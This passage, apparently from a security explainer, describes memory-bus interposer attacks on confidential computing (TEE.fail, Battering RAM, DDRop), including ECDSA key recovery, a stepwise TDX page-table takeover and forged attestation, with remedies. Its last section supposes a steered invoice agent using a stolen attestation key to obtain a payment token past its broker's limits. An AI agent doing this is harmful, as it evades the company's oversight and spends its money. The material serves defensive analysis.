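in memory:   tag_i = MAC(D_i, c_i)                     for i = 0, 1, 2, 3
in memory:   tag_c = MAC(c_0, c_1, c_2, c_3, root)
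on the chip: root
```

MAC is a function that computes a tag with a secret key. Suppose the counters c_0 to c_3 are 5, 2, 7 and 3, and the root, a counter stored on the chip, is 17. The broker writes a new total into D_2, which raises c_2 to 8 and the root to 18. The attacker then restores the old contents of memory, including c_2 = 7 and the old tag_c. The attacker can't reach the root, so it is still 18, and when the processor uses it to recompute tag_c, the result doesn't match the old tag.

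Gueron's processor then blocks all further memory requests until someone restarts the machine, which also changes the keys. Each forgery attempt has a 1 in 2^56 chance of success, and Gueron estimates that succeeding would take about two million years even if each restart took only a millisecond.

The real tree had more levels, with eight counters in each group. Programs could use 96 MB of the 128 MB set aside. Reading one 64-byte block could require six fetches from memory, though a cache of recent counters usually reduced this number. A Go-playing program that fit entirely in the protected memory ran 5.5% slower on average and 14% slower at worst.

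This design doesn't scale well. It used 4 KB of on-chip storage to protect 96 MB. At the same ratio, protecting 512 GB would take about 21 MB on the chip, or the tree would need four or five more levels, each of which can add another fetch. *SecScale* (2024) reports that the overhead limited enclaves to between 128 and 256 MB. Intel says in a support note that it replaced the tree with AES-XTS on its server processors, raising protected memory to 512 GB per processor.

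People who followed Intel's change knew that it weakened memory protection. In a message on the Linux kernel mailing list, Dr. Greg (2020) quotes draft documentation warning that the new scheme lost "integrity and anti-replay protection". According to the draft, an attacker would need an interposer to exploit this loss.

### Interposers

An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. Every signal between the processor and that module passes through it. A passive interposer copies the signals to a measuring instrument, while an active one also changes or blocks some of them.

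For years, cost seemed to limit the danger. Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, watched which addresses an enclave used, since processors don't encrypt addresses, and worked out secrets from the pattern. Their 2020 paper put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Since 2025, researchers have built interposers for much less:

| Attack | Memory and platforms | Cost | Access the attacker needs | Result |
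|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4; Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Physical access to the server | SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5; Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system's kernel | Intel key that certifies attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD guest |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4; Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | Limited access to the motherboard | Reading and writing of SGX memory; replay |
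| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5; Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 in parts | One brief visit, then control of the hypervisor and firmware | On TDX, a guest's memory in plaintext and forged measurements |

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory. Newer servers use DDR5, whose higher speed makes interposers harder to build.

### Reading keys from repeated ciphertext

WireTap and TEE.fail both use a passive interposer and a dictionary. WireTap, the earlier attack, extracted the key that signs SGX attestation reports on Intel's third-generation Xeon processors, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the method to DDR5 and TDX. They built their interposer with tweezers and a simple soldering iron, and recorded the signals with outdated logic analysers sold cheaply second-hand.

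The equipment could observe only one memory channel, but Intel requires at least eight modules, or 16 channels, before it enables SGX or TDX. The researchers therefore worked out which addresses belonged to the observed channel and changed the kernel to place the enclave's important data there. They emptied the processor's caches so that the data had to travel over the channel, and they controlled the enclave's progress closely enough to record at the right moment.

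Their target was a signature made with ECDSA, a common method based on elliptic curves. For each signature, the program picks a secret number k and publishes two values, r and s. With private key d, message hash h and a public prime n:

```
s = (h + r·d) / k      modulo n
d = (s·k − h) / r      modulo n
```

Everything on the right of the second line is public except k, so anyone who learns k for a single signature can compute the private key d. With toy numbers n = 13, h = 3, r = 7, s = 3 and k = 4, the private key satisfies 7d = 9 modulo 13, so d = 5.

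The program computes r from k a few bits at a time, using one table entry for each group of bits. Careful programmers hide which entry is used by making the program take the same time and access the same addresses whatever k is. But the chosen entry still appears in memory, and its ciphertext matches one in the attacker's dictionary. Chuang and colleagues matched the entries, reconstructed k and obtained the key from one signing operation.

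Researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. These processors support ciphertext hiding, but it does not stop attacks that use a board attached to the wires between the processor and memory.

Code that is safe against timing attacks may therefore still leak its keys on a server with an interposer. A separate HSM would protect the company's payment key here, as it would against StackWarp.

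### Redirecting addresses and dropping writes

An attacker can also exploit missing freshness by giving one memory location two addresses, which is called aliasing. The processor protects the first address but lets ordinary software use the second, so that software can save the protected ciphertext and restore it later. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with about $10 of equipment and one-time physical access to the memory module. Intel's platforms already checked for aliases, and AMD added a check afterward.

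Battering RAM gets past start-up checks by using an interposer that behaves normally until the server is running. It then redirects protected addresses "with just a flip of a switch", the researchers said in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025). KU Leuven, where several of them work, says the module costs less than €50. Intel says the attack gives arbitrary read and write access to memory that SGX protects.

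The same trick is impractical on DDR5, which sends commands to the memory in a different format. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that blocks writes instead of redirecting memory accesses. A memory module that receives a garbled command ignores it and sends the processor an alert. The DDRop interposer garbles a write command and blocks the alert, so the processor behaves as if the write had succeeded while the module keeps the old data. The interposer runs at full DDR5 speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

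To turn a dropped write into control of memory on Intel TDX, the attacker starts a confidential virtual machine of his own and proceeds as follows:

1. He leaves ciphertext of his choice in an unused page of memory.
2. Through the hypervisor, he has Intel's trusted firmware use that page for his machine's page table, the map from the machine's addresses to physical memory.
3. The firmware clears the page by writing empty entries. The interposer drops these writes.
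4. The firmware now treats his old data as a valid map, and his virtual machine can reach any physical address.

This works every time, and in TDX's default mode it lets the attacker damage the encrypted settings of another customer's virtual machine. Each attempt has a 50% chance of switching on debug mode, as in Fabricked. Once debug mode is on, the hypervisor can copy the victim's memory in plaintext. The attacker then restores the original ciphertext, and the victim's attestation status never changes.

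The attacker can also change the measurement of his own machine. It is stored in the machine's settings, which are encrypted under a key that the machine can already use, so he can directly replace it with the approved program's measurement. Intel's firmware then signs a false report, as AMD's security processor did in Fabricked.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers describe DDRop as the first active interposer attack on DDR5. They released the board designs and code. The $159 figure excludes research and assembly, but the published designs save others most of the research.

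### What one stolen attestation key can do

DDRop requires access to the opened server for every forged report, whereas TEE.fail requires it only once, to extract a key. Intel gives each machine a certified key that certifies the attestation keys on that machine. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key and used it to certify an attestation key they had made themselves. They could then sign SGX or TDX reports with any contents on any computer.

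Suppose an attacker does this with a server he bought second-hand. He contacts the invoice company's key service, which has never communicated with that server, and answers its nonce with a report he forged on his laptop. The report contains the approved measurement and the settings of a fully updated machine. The key service verifies the certificate chain up to Intel's root key, accepts the report and encrypts the payment token with the attacker's public key.

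The attacker has no TEE at his end of the connection. The nonce doesn't help, because he can sign a new report for every challenge. Checking firmware versions doesn't help either, since Chuang and colleagues took their key from a machine that Intel's attestation system rated "UpToDate". Like the root seed of an AMD Milan chip, one such key threatens every company whose key service accepts any genuine processor, even if the company's own cloud provider is honest and careful.

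The forgery also undermines attestation for GPUs. A GPU with confidential computing signs its own report, which a customer combines with the report for the virtual machine using the GPU. Chuang and colleagues could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it came from theirs. They paired this genuine report with a forged TDX report to make it appear that a protected virtual machine was using the GPU. They tried this with two applications built on dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was an interface to a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without TEE protection.

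If the invoice agent sent its prompts to such a service, the operator could read every invoice and bank account number in them. The operator could also change the model's answers, including its tool calls, and the agent would have no reason to distrust them.

An attacker who can observe memory traffic can also recover some secrets without first extracting an attestation key. Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its contracts' data confidential, gives all its validators the same master key inside SGX enclaves. Chuang and colleagues read one validator's private key from the memory traffic and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's data.

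### Whether physical attacks count

Intel and AMD don't treat these attacks as flaws in their products. Intel says that WireTap and Battering RAM fall outside the protection it has described since 2021, and it didn't plan to assign them a vulnerability number. Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

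The companies did disclose the limit. Intel's white paper on TDX states that TDX doesn't defend against physical attacks that replay memory, and DDRop is such an attack. The paper is less clear about TEE.fail, because it says TDX strengthens the defence against limited forms of physical attack, such as capturing memory contents. The Confidential Computing Consortium's 2022 threat model goes further and covers eavesdropping on the wires between processor and memory. A customer who read only the consortium's paper would expect protection that the chip makers say they don't offer.

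The DDRop paper responds that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the servers. It also cites technicians with access to the racks, tampering with servers during delivery, and governments that compel access. Chuang and colleagues point to networks that anyone can join with a machine at home by presenting a valid attestation report, which gives the person the TEE is meant to restrain physical access to the hardware.

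The vendors' position is reasonable for a server in a guarded data centre, where a stranger would struggle to fit a board unnoticed. It is much weaker for attestation, because an attacker can use a key stolen from one server anywhere. Even a customer who chooses a careful cloud provider can't guard every server whose certificates its key service accepts.

### Remedies and their costs

*Cryptographic integrity.* Intel (2026) describes a memory mode that stores a 28-bit check value with each 64-byte block. A random change passes the check about once in 268 million attempts, so the mode makes it much harder to tamper with another customer's memory. Intel recommends it against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM and offers it on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. But repeated values still encrypt the same way, so the mode doesn't address TEE.fail.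 It also doesn't guarantee that a read returns the latest write (freshness), and under DDRop an attacker can still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine.

New memory encryption with counters and a tree would address both weaknesses, but it would be slower and use more memory. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode can't change the encryption engine in current processors, so customers would need new chips. *TEE Anchor* calls waiting for those chips unrealistic as of 2026. Manufacturers could also build memory into the processor package, which would leave no slot for an interposer, but the BadRAM researchers note that such memory is inflexible and limited in size.

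*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes that a confidential virtual machine prove it runs in a known data centre, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines. A simpler version is a list of individual processors that the customer's key service will accept. An attacker with a second-hand server then gets no keys, because the server's certificate belongs to a processor that isn't on the list. But someone has to update the list whenever the provider replaces a server. The customer also has to trust what the operator says about its machines and staff, which using a TEE was meant to avoid, and the check doesn't protect against a technician who opens a server on the list.

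The chip maker can revoke a stolen key's certificate, and key services that check for revocation will then reject it. But someone has to discover the theft first, and a forged report looks exactly like a real one. Revocation also can't recover secrets that a key service has already released. Giving the same machine a new key doesn't help as long as its owner can extract that one too.

For the invoice company, a list of accepted processors is probably the best of these. The company rents a few servers from one provider, so the list is short, and the provider is a business it can identify and sue. A volunteer network with thousands of anonymous machines has no comparable option.

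### Where a compromised agent comes in

Each of these attacks requires someone to install a circuit board in the server, so an agent can't start one alone. Once a DDRop interposer is in place, the rest of the attack runs entirely in software. If someone installed one before the server was delivered, a maintenance agent that controlled the server's hypervisor and firmware could do everything a human attacker could.

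A stolen attestation key is more useful to an agent because it is a short string that can be copied to any machine. Suppose the company keeps the payment token in a broker, and an attacker who steers the invoice agent gives it a stolen key. If the agent can run programs and reach the key service over the network, it can forge a report that carries the broker's measurement and use it to request the token. Measurements aren't secret, and some developers publish them so that users can check their software. The forged report defeats the company's separation between agent and broker, although neither program has a flaw. The list of accepted processors would prevent this, as would a network rule that lets only the broker's machine contact the key service.

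A dishonest operator could similarly help an agent by using an interposer to read the token from the broker's memory and emailing it to the agent, which could then pay without the broker's limits. But an operator who has the token can make the payments himself. The agent is useful to him mainly as cover, because the provider's records would show payments from the company's own machine.
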